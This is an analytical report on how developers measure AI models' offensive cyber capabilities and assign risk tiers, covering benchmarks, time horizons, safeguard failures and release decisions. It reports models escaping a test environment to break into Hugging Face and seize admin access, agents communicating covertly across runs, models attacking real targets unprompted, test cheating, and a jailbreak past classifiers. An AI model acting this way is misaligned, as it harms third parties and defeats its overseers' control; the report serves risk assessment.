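Many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Some of the results they used came from an early version of Mythos Preview, saved during its development, that was close to GPT-5.5, and others came from tests that both models had nearly saturated. The difference became clear only when newer, unsaturated tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out. The index may understate Mythos Preview's lead. The April version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, but Epoch AI had to leave this result out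 because the AI Security Institute had not published an average score.

The index mostly measures how well models build exploits, but the first of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical also requires finding the flaws. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated test for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. That number exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, just as Mythos Preview became available to Anthropic's partners. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free usage to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that were false alarms.

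### When a model tops every test

An index stays useful longer than any single test in it, but it fails in the same way once a model gets full marks on every test, because full marks give no upper limit for the model's ability. The formula in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* would still give such a model a finite score because it includes a small penalty on large values, but the penalty would determine that score.

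Epoch AI's *Methodology* prevents this in the company's general index by including a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The cyber index has a looser requirement of two cyber tests. It now draws on 34 added cyber tests, so it should take longer to saturate than the June version.

Astra still fails most of the tasks in ExploitGym and in Irregular's FrontierCyber, so it has not saturated every test. However, a test can help to place a model only if enough other models have taken it under comparable conditions, and the newest tests often lack such results. Zero Energy, for example, was beaten in its first round, according to Kovacs (2026) in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. Astra succeeded there where Sol failed, which ranks Astra above Sol but gives little idea of how far apart they are in ability.

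### From a rank to a tier

Even a precise index score would not show which tier a model is in. Epoch AI calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" because the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Someone still has to determine which scores correspond to the abilities in the tier's definition.

The obvious way to do this is to use models whose tier is settled. OpenAI placed Sol below Critical and Astra at Critical. If the index tracked the tier perfectly, the threshold would lie between their two scores, and any model that scored below Sol would be below Critical. A model that scored between Sol and Astra could be on either side. The estimate would also repeat any mistake OpenAI made in placing Sol, which depended on a strict reading of words like "hardened".

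A single index score can also hide the weakness that keeps a model out of a tier, because strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. A real attack fails if any necessary step fails. AISI compared GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight (publicly downloadable) model it had tested, with older closed models and found that it performed like Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only like Opus 4.5 on long attacks through a network.

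The choice of tests also affects the balance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the general index, that splitting a test into two similar halves would double its weight. In the June version of the cyber index, the institute's capture-the-flag puzzles counted as four tests, one for each level of difficulty.

A developer could avoid the problem by defining a tier as an index score, for example 10 points above its best model's score. That tier would be measurable and unreached, as the EU Code requires, but it wouldn't correspond to any particular danger. Its meaning could also shift slightly, because old models' scores can change when Epoch AI adds new results.

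### Cyber time horizons

Time horizons use a unit that is easier to connect to a tier. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR developed the measure for software tasks, and other groups have applied it to hacking.

*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an early estimate from June 2025 that combined five tests. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, made a later one with help from ten professional security experts (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). The British institute AISI uses a stricter success rate of 80% in its own estimates (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

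| Study | Success rate | Example of a horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | 6 minutes for the best models | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | About 3 hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.7 months since 2024; 9.8 months since 2019 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months (8 in its November 2025 estimate) |

The recent doubling times are similar, but the time horizons are harder to reconcile. A six-minute horizon in June 2025 would have grown to about 18 minutes by February 2026 if it doubled every five months, but Lyptus Research found a horizon of three hours, ten times as long, for models released that month. Faster progress may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from different tasks, budgets and estimates of human time. At these growth rates, a tenfold error in the starting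 horizon can make a forecast wrong by about a year and a half.

Suppose a tier began at the ability to find flaws that would take one expert a month, or about 160 working hours, to find. (Meta's zero-day scenario is similar but refers to teams of experts.) From a horizon of three hours in February 2026, models would need nearly six more doublings to reach that threshold. This would happen in late 2028 if the horizon doubled every 5.7 months, and in late 2030 if it doubled every 9.8 months.

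*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) sets out a simple explanation of why horizons might grow exponentially. Suppose a task has n steps, each fails independently with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task. The longest task the model completes with probability q then has:

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) / ε

With a failure rate of 1% per step, the model gets through 69 steps half the time, but only 22 steps 80% of the time and 5 steps 95% of the time. Halving the failure rate roughly doubles all three numbers of steps, so if the failure rate falls by a constant fraction each month, the horizon grows exponentially. Raising the required reliability from 50% to 80% cuts the horizon to about a third, which at a doubling time of 5.7 months would delay reaching the threshold by about nine months.

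Real attacks don't fit this explanation very well. A model can notice a mistake and try again, which lets it go further than the formula predicts. But a hardened target may require one step that the model can't do, however long it keeps working. "Hardened" describes the strength of the defences, so a developer can't estimate it from a scale of hours without first showing that the two are correlated.

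Extrapolation also assumes that the pace of progress stays the same, but that pace has changed before. The frontier of Epoch AI's general index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Ho and colleagues calculated that a forecast made that month would have underestimated progress over the following year. New accelerations are also hard to confirm quickly. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

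Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tests were saturated. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could produce. None of these tasks takes an expert more than 12 hours. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

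*The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, disputes that there was a jump and argues that the cyber abilities of models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5 follow a longstanding trend. The disagreement is partly about how much data to include, since a change that stands out against the last 18 months can fit a curve drawn through many years. If the Forum is right, forecasts are more trustworthy, but that is no reason to think a model is in a lower tier, because steady progress also crosses thresholds.

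A short doubling time doesn't always mean large gains. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of ordinary work tasks, explains that if a model's success rate hardly depends on task length, a tiny improvement at every length greatly increases the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. The horizon then doubles quickly while the model completes almost no additional work. To estimate a tier, it is therefore safer to track the success rate on tasks like those in the tier's definition.

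### The Claude Code campaign

Incidents provide a different kind of evidence, which sometimes contradicts the test results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025, reported higher cyber scores than for earlier models. But the model still failed the hardest challenges, and feedback from expert testers suggested that it was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations".

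In November, Anthropic disclosed that attackers it believed to be state-sponsored had used Claude Code, its coding agent, in a large espionage campaign. The AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from scouting targets to extracting data. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, before Sonnet 4.5 was available, so the attackers almost certainly used an older model that scored lower on the same kinds of test.

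It is hard to see how a weaker model could do most of the work in a real campaign if Sonnet 4.5 could not conduct "mostly-autonomous" operations. Perhaps people still directed the campaign and had built software that divided it into manageable jobs, while Anthropic's testers meant operations without that help. The claim that Sonnet 4.5 could not conduct "advanced" operations is easier to defend, because the attackers relied mainly on common open-source tools.

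The campaign is evidence about the middle tiers. It suggests a 2025 model could automate much of an attack on real organisations, which is close to OpenAI's Tier 2. It gives little reason to think the model could develop zero-day exploits for hardened systems. Attackers with ordinary tools can do serious damage without the abilities that define the top tier.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, bears more directly on the top tier. OpenAI was running internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards when its models escaped the test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to ExploitGym. There they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of at least one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's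 own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI (2026), they used previously unknown flaws and didn't need the source code. OpenAI concluded that abilities seen in simulated networks "do apply in real-world settings", which seems right. The models also moved through a company's network, a skill that OpenAI's later browser and kernel tests of Astra did not cover.

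It is less clear which model this evidence is about. OpenAI at first attributed the incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Its August account attributed most of the activity to an internal research model about the same size as Sol. Sol's agents reproduced one exploit and copied some private data. The incident therefore only slightly weakens the case for placing Sol below Critical, even though it began within days of Sol's system card. It isn't direct evidence about Astra, because no model planned for release took part in the break-in, and OpenAI treated the incident and Astra's test results as separate warnings.

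The incident also doesn't show whether the research model met the Critical definition. Many agents shared discoveries across runs that should have been separate, so together they achieved more than one agent might have. Their combined result is a fair measure of the danger, since an attacker could also run many agents, but it is a poor guide to what a single agent can do. Some of the access came from passwords and keys that people had left exposed online, and a system entered with a leaked key may not count as hardened.

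Some outsiders drew a firmer conclusion. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works on cyber defence, cites the espionage campaign and the Hugging Face incident as signs that AI has crossed "a critical threshold", from helping hackers to operating autonomously. A model could operate autonomously against weakly defended targets and still be well below OpenAI's Critical tier.

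### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

Some sceptics of Mythos Preview pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on a range of tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. This argument treats the absence of incidents as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and such evidence is usually weak.

The public learns of an incident only if somebody misuses the model, the victim or the developer notices, and somebody traces the attack to the model and discloses it. Suppose the chances of these three steps within six months are 50%, 50% and 40% for a model in the tier. The chance of a public incident is then only 10%. For a model below the tier, suppose the chance of a public incident is 0.5%, because investigators may credit the model with work that people did.

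A developer that starts at 30% should raise its estimate to about 90% after an incident of this kind, but lower it only to 28% after six months without one.

The Hugging Face incident shows how easily people can miss such activity, even under favourable conditions. OpenAI was running the models on its own computers and could read their written reasoning. Unauthorised communication between agents began on 12 May. One internal team noticed some of it later that month, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. OpenAI didn't connect its models to the break-in until 20 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the software developer Willison quotes it as saying the model involved was "still not known".

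Developers' records of deliberate misuse have gaps as well. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because it knew enough about what their users had done. The study can't include attackers Anthropic never caught, or those who ran an open-weight model on their own machines.

A developer also has to assign a model to a tier before release, when outsiders have had no chance to misuse it, so the most useful incidents are those involving earlier models. If an older model has carried out an attack, a stronger successor can probably do so too, and the developer can treat that attack as a minimum for the new model's capability. A lack of incidents involving the older model does not set an upper limit on what the new one can do.

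Better detection would make an absence of reported incidents more informative. If developers monitored all use of a model and reported what they found, the chance of learning about an incident involving a model in the tier might rise from 10% to 60%. Six months without a reported incident would then lower the estimated chance that the model is in the tier from 30% to 15%, which is still above the 5% at which the developer in the earlier example could leave out the safeguards.

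## Judging overall risk instead of placing a model in a tier

The developer in these examples would apply the safeguards whether its estimate was 15%, 30% or 90%. It could reasonably stop asking which tier the model is in and instead ask how much harm to expect once the safeguards are in place.

Suppose again that an unprotected model in the tier would cause an average loss of $20 billion, and assume for simplicity that a model below the tier would cause none. Let p be the probability that the model is in the tier, and let f be the share of the harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. The expected loss is then p × f × $20 billion.

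| Share of harm that gets past the safeguards | Expected loss if the model has a 30% chance of being in the tier | Expected loss if the model is certainly in the tier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $6 million | $20 million |
| 1% | $60 million | $200 million |
| 10% | $600 million | $2 billion |

A developer that accepts an expected loss of up to $50 million can release the model in the first row but not in the other two, whether its estimate is 30% or 100%. Proof that the model is in the tier would therefore not change the decision, though better safeguards could. Such proof would matter only if the acceptable loss lay between the two figures in a row.

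Similarly, Anthropic says in the Claude Mythos Preview system card that when its safeguards already keep a risk low, it may spend less effort on determining whether the model has crossed the threshold, because that question is then "less load-bearing".

Capability tiers also don't account for who can use a model. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model weights to a small group of vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5 and to the general public as Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards against hacking and biological misuse. Both releases would be in the same capability tier, although they carry very different risks.

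### Why Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold even before the company rewrote it in February 2026. Earlier that month, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the policy defined none "at any AI Safety Level" and that hacking ability instead required ongoing assessment. The capability that the Frontier Model Forum listed for Anthropic was therefore probably one that the company monitored without required safeguards. Neither Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) nor its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added a cyber threshold.

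Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first overall assessment under the new policy, explains how the company chooses which risks to cover. Anthropic prefers to concentrate on a few threats that are likely, very damaging, and to which AI clearly contributes. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change that pattern. It gives more attention to threats that come with little warning, because they are harder to respond to in time.

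By these criteria, hacking is a borderline case. The policy reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and no cyberattack so far has come close. But a model that finds zero-days in major browsers is a specific reason to expect that to change. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi understands the argument that hacking is not catastrophic enough by itself, but still finds its exclusion odd and thinks Anthropic needs to deal with it in practice.

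Anthropic has also been moving away from fixed levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025, it dropped a plan to define the tests for each level by the time its models reached the level below, because capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". That plan resembled the requirement to define an unreached tier that the EU Code introduced a few months later.

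Anthropic also said it rewrote the policy in 2026 because fixed lists of safeguards had proved too rigid, and because if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do whatever other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic later clarified that it can pause development even when the policy does not require it to.

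### Three release decisions

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the public even though it judged that the model had saturated all of the company's current cyber tests. It was worried about unskilled groups attacking on a larger scale and about poorly resourced states gaining the abilities of the best hacking teams. It judged the overall risk using test results, its own red-teaming and intelligence about real attacks, rather than making a tier finding. It concluded that Opus 4.6 was meaningfully more useful to attackers and defenders but failed many of the hardest tasks. In work on the Firefox browser, for example, the model turned known flaws into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

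Anthropic responded with faster misuse detection and warned that it might block malicious traffic in real time, but it did not say how much misuse these safeguards would catch. Its reassurance was based mostly on what the model could not do, which made it closer to an informal inability argument than to a calculation of risk under safeguards.

Two months later, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. The main evidence was that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers with little human guidance. Outside testers reported that it had completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. But it failed on a simulated industrial control system and found no new way out of a properly configured, patched sandbox.

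These results would have been hard to fit into OpenAI's tiers. The browser and operating-system exploits suggest Critical, while the failure against the patched sandbox suggests a lower tier. Anthropic did not have to choose a tier before deciding how to release the model. It gave the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and monitored their use without blocking it, so that they could do defensive work.

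This is probably the best example of the approach working, but Anthropic stated that the restriction "does not stem from" requirements in its scaling policy. Releasing the model to everyone would not have broken a cyber threshold, whatever the company thought of the risk.

Fable 5 followed on 9 June. According to Anthropic, the underlying model was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so weaker capabilities cannot have been the reason for its general release. The safeguards had changed. Classifiers, programs that sort requests by type, now detected cyber tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks.

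This time Anthropic used evidence about its classifiers in place of a tier finding. The AI Security Institute, bug bounty participants, Anthropic's own staff and other outside testers all tried to get past the classifiers. Anthropic concluded that breaking its cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

The public release lasted only a few days before it was suspended. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored the model on 1 July, after 19 days. The cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and the US Commerce Department had imposed export controls. Anthropic had allowed for this possibility, so the jailbreak doesn't contradict its wording, but "extremely difficult" gives little indication of how soon somebody will succeed.

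A jailbreak can unlock one minor behaviour or almost everything a model can do. Anthropic noted that there was no agreed way to describe the difference and proposed a five-level scale, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The scale sorts failures of Anthropic's safeguards against hacking into tiers, although the company's scaling policy has no tiers for hacking itself.

### The compliance framework

Anthropic does have a tiered system for evaluating models on cyber offence in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet the requirements of California's SB 53 and other laws. It published the framework shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The framework is separate from the scaling policy, which remains voluntary.

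The two documents also define catastrophe differently. The compliance framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, as catastrophic, which is far below the existential threats that the scaling policy addresses. This probably explains why only the compliance framework covers hacking, since a cyberattack could plausibly cause $1 billion in damage without destabilising the world.

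It is much harder to tell which tier Anthropic's models are in. The framework's announcement does not list the cyber tiers. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview system card covers tests under both documents, but the card's cyber chapter does not assign the model a tier. The executive summary for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 does not give a cyber tier either, although it does assess the model against the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic treats the model as having reached the threshold for known weapons and judges, with less confidence than before, that it has not reached the threshold for novel weapons.

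These accounts therefore show that Anthropic considers the models dangerous enough to restrict, but not which legal cyber tier it thinks they have reached. If the company had named the tier and the evidence for it, outsiders could have compared its judgement of Mythos 5 with OpenAI's judgement of Astra.

### Measuring the safeguards

Judging overall risk replaces one hard measurement, the model's tier, with another, the failure rate of its safeguards. In the table above, uncertainty about the tier changes the expected loss by a factor of about three, while the three failure rates for the safeguards differ by a factor of 100. A developer that doesn't know how often its safeguards fail therefore gains little by not having to determine the tier.

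Showing that a safeguard rarely fails takes a lot of testing. If every attempt to break it were independent and typical of real attackers, 299 attempts without a success would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% succeed. Showing that fewer than 0.1% succeed would take nearly 3,000. Real jailbreaks are a greater risk than these rates suggest because people share them. The first attacker may need thousands of attempts, but someone who copies the method may succeed almost every time.

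A classifier may also judge each request correctly and still miss an attack. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of Anthropic's second risk report, describes campaigns in which no single request looks harmful. Anthropic caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests. This is one reason it wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days.

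The same summary describes safeguards that failed for some time before anyone at Anthropic noticed. In April 2026, contractors used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key that gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day, but restricted access was the main protection for that model. Separately, traffic from companies that supply human feedback ran for eleven months without the classifiers that block biological misuse, during which about 50,000 people produced roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged.

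The second case concerns biology, but it directly tests the method. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Its argument relied partly on real-time classifiers, which were missing from a large amount of traffic at the time. In August, it raised its rating of the risk. A later review of the stored exchanges found no evidence of worrying misuse, so the gap may have done no harm.

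Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and someone who stole them could run the model without any of Anthropic's classifiers. According to the February report, Anthropic's protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company. States are also among those most likely to want a model that finds zero-days.

The developer still has to measure capability. The $20 billion in the example is an estimate of what attackers could do with the model when the safeguards fail, and a saturated test gives no upper limit for that either. Anthropic's reports show the same dependence on capability tests in another area. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August report, in which Anthropic is less confident than before about an unreleased model because the most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.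 The exact tier matters less only if the safeguards would be good enough even if the model were as capable as the evidence allows.

### Commitments without a fixed line

Fixed tiers give outsiders a standard to check a developer against. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, it could point to a tier and the safeguards listed for it. Nobody could have made the same complaint about Opus 4.6's hacking ability, because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

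Defenders of the risk approach can reply that a threshold nobody can measure doesn't constrain anyone either. Anthropic's experience supports them. Under its previous policy, a model crossed the threshold for automated research if it could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the tests meant to rule this out, so Anthropic relied largely on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. Eleven thought the model probably couldn't do the job even with three more months of work on its tools, three thought it probably could with that work, and two thought it already could.

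Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reports that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card mentions no similar follow-up with the other eleven. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, and it may well have been right, but no outsider could have used this threshold to prove it wrong. The company also prepared a separate report on sabotage risk, partly so that compliance would not depend on such subjective judgements.

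The reply is strongest when a developer may treat a threshold as uncrossed until somebody proves otherwise. It is weaker when uncertainty counts against the developer, because a threshold that can't be measured can still bind a company that has promised to act when it can't rule out a crossing. In August 2026, OpenAI could not determine whether Astra was Critical, but the threshold still led to restrictions because OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as a reason to act.

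Developers could also set thresholds for safeguard failures. For example, a developer could promise to withdraw a model within a day of confirming a jailbreak at the top of a published severity scale. Outsiders could check whether the developer kept this promise more easily than they could check a claim about what the model can do, if someone independent judged the severity.

### Outside reviews

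To address the problem of accountability, Anthropic proposes that third parties eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. For now, its policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the public version leaves out important information and the report covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic currently defines such a model by its ability to speed up AI research, so no level of hacking ability can trigger a review on its own.

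Such scrutiny can expose weak arguments. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, and criticises the argument's rigour. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version in response. But the review covered only automated research, and the February report had no cyber chapter to review.

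The August report has none either, according to rud.is, even though hacking influenced much of it. In late July, the AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and removing their normal safeguards. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets without authorisation. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and in the most serious case the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

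Largely because of this, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The report therefore counts hacking that a model does on its own, but does not rate the risk that people will use the model to attack others. thezvi also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

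## Whether failing a hard test shows that a model lacks the ability

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a company network simulated by the AI Security Institute (AISI). Someone who wants to rule out a tier will say this shows that Sol can't carry out this kind of attack, while someone who favours precaution will say only that it didn't with the time, tools and instructions it had. According to Thesis9, AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

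Much of the disagreement about placing models in tiers is about whether failing a test shows inability. An inability argument works only if it does, and the weaker the evidence for that, the more often a developer will have to admit that it can't rule out a tier. OpenAI placed Sol below Critical because Sol failed to build complete exploits, but its governance framework treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability. These positions are compatible only if OpenAI had further reason to think that Sol's test performance was close to its real limits.

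### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A model that completes a task has at least the ability the task requires, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have it without the testers bringing it out. Barnett and Thiergart made this point early, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They argue that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because there are "no principled methods to tell whether capabilities are being optimally elicited".

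Their main example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory bug. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools, and it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. The low score was mostly due to the original scaffolding, so anyone who had used it to assign the model a risk tier would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

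The lower bound that a pass sets on a model's ability can also be wrong, because a pass shows that the model has the intended skill only if the model used it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes an AISI study in which all five models took shortcuts or broke the rules of hacking tests, GPT-5.4 in about 14% of its runs. Testers can usually check how a model passed by reading the transcript, but they can't learn from the transcript of a failed run what the model would have done with better tools.

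Failing the test is still some evidence that a model lacks the ability. Barnett and Thiergart say only that failure is not strong evidence by itself. Its strength depends on what share of models in the tier would have passed. In the earlier example, a developer starts with a 30% chance that its model is in the tier, and 1% of models below the tier would pass the test.

| Share of models in the tier that would pass | Estimated chance that the model is in the tier, after a failure |
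|---|---|
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

In the earlier example about safeguards, the developer could leave them out once the estimate fell below 5%. A single failure lowers the estimate that far only if at least 88% of models in the tier would have passed the test. That pass rate is demanding because it depends on both the choice of task and the quality of the elicitation, but it isn't obviously impossible.

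Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about the risk that people will misuse a model. For misuse, testers need to find only the abilities that attackers could find, and they can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training or permission to train the model further. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably find more than amateurs could but might not match a state. Testers also lose their advantage if someone steals the weights. The standard is higher for the risk that a model will act on its own, because it might use abilities that no tester found.

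OpenAI's definition of its Critical threshold doesn't specify who must be able to elicit the ability. On a generous reading, showing that no realistic attacker could elicit it would be enough to show that the threshold is unreached. On a strict reading, Barnett and Thiergart's objection applies in full.

### The token-budget study

Testers limit the tokens, turns or money a model can use on each attempt. Until late 2025, these limits rarely changed the results of hacking tests. Models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so with higher limits they mostly kept failing in the same ways.

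AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint study with Irregular that checked whether this was still true. Each organisation ran some of its private hacking tasks on frontier models, some released before November 2025 and some during that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both helped the models keep a usable record of long attempts, because the full history would not have fit in the context window.

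With 10 to 50 times the usual token budget, the recent models succeeded more often and solved some tasks for the first time. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also improved with the extra budget, but by less.

In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase takes about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 percentage points. On the same trend, the success rate at 1 million tokens would be about zero, and a tester who stopped there would record complete failure even though the model might succeed 30% of the time at 50 million.

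The study's samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to measure success rates precisely. AISI couldn't fully separate the scaffolding's contribution from the models', although newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffolding. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest the effect doesn't hold for all software engineering tasks.

Later hacking results fit the pattern. When AISI measured time horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. It also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit, so the limit had caused all its earlier failures on that task.

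Zero Energy is an even better example. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run there used 73.1 million tokens and took 15.4 hours. Even the joint study's limit of 50 million tokens would therefore have turned at least half of the model's twelve successes into failures. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours, so it would have failed more often than not under a one-day limit, and AISI might have reported that the network was beyond the model's ability.

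### Whether any budget is large enough

A failure at a fixed budget shows that the model doesn't reliably succeed at that budget. To conclude more, a tester needs to know how performance changes at larger budgets, and so far it has mostly kept rising. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two of AISI's cyber ranges, at different budgets, and found "no observed plateau".

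Money isn't yet the main obstacle to testing with larger token budgets. In the joint study, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while Irregular's hardest ones approached $100. If the model in AISI's illustration kept gaining 5.4 points each time the token budget doubled, it would reach a 50% success rate at about 650 million tokens, which would cost less than $800 per attempt if costs grew in proportion. Testers need many tasks and repeated attempts, which raises the total, but it is still small compared with the losses from a wrong decision about a frontier model.

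Still, if the curve might keep rising, testing can't establish an absolute upper bound, however much the developer spends. Ten more doublings from 50 million tokens would cost up to about $60,000 per attempt, which is too much for most criminals but trivial for a state. A developer can therefore support a more modest finding, that the model fails even with a larger budget than the attackers in question would spend. This would be easier if the tier's definition included a budget, which OpenAI's definition of Critical does not.

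A finding of this kind would also go out of date quickly. The median cost of solving Zero Energy was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released about eleven weeks later. A task that is too expensive for an attacker this year may be affordable with the next model, so the developer would have to test again.

Irregular has proposed choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests setting the budget near the lowest point.

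That works for measuring an ability a model has, but it is less useful for showing that a model lacks one. If no attempt succeeds, the cost per success is undefined and has no lowest point. If some attempts succeed, the lowest point gives the most economical budget, but the success rate may keep rising well beyond it. Attackers who care more about getting in than about efficiency would spend more than that budget.

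### The institute's cyber ranges

When a model never completes a test, evaluators can still measure its partial progress, as AISI does on its cyber ranges. AISI estimates that one of these ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so its seven unfinished attempts are weak evidence about the limits of its ability.

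Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. AISI warned against concluding from this failure that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The Decoder points out in *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* that the ranges can't show whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skills or because it couldn't sustain a plan over a long attack. The difference matters to a developer because better scaffolding or a human partner may fix poor planning.

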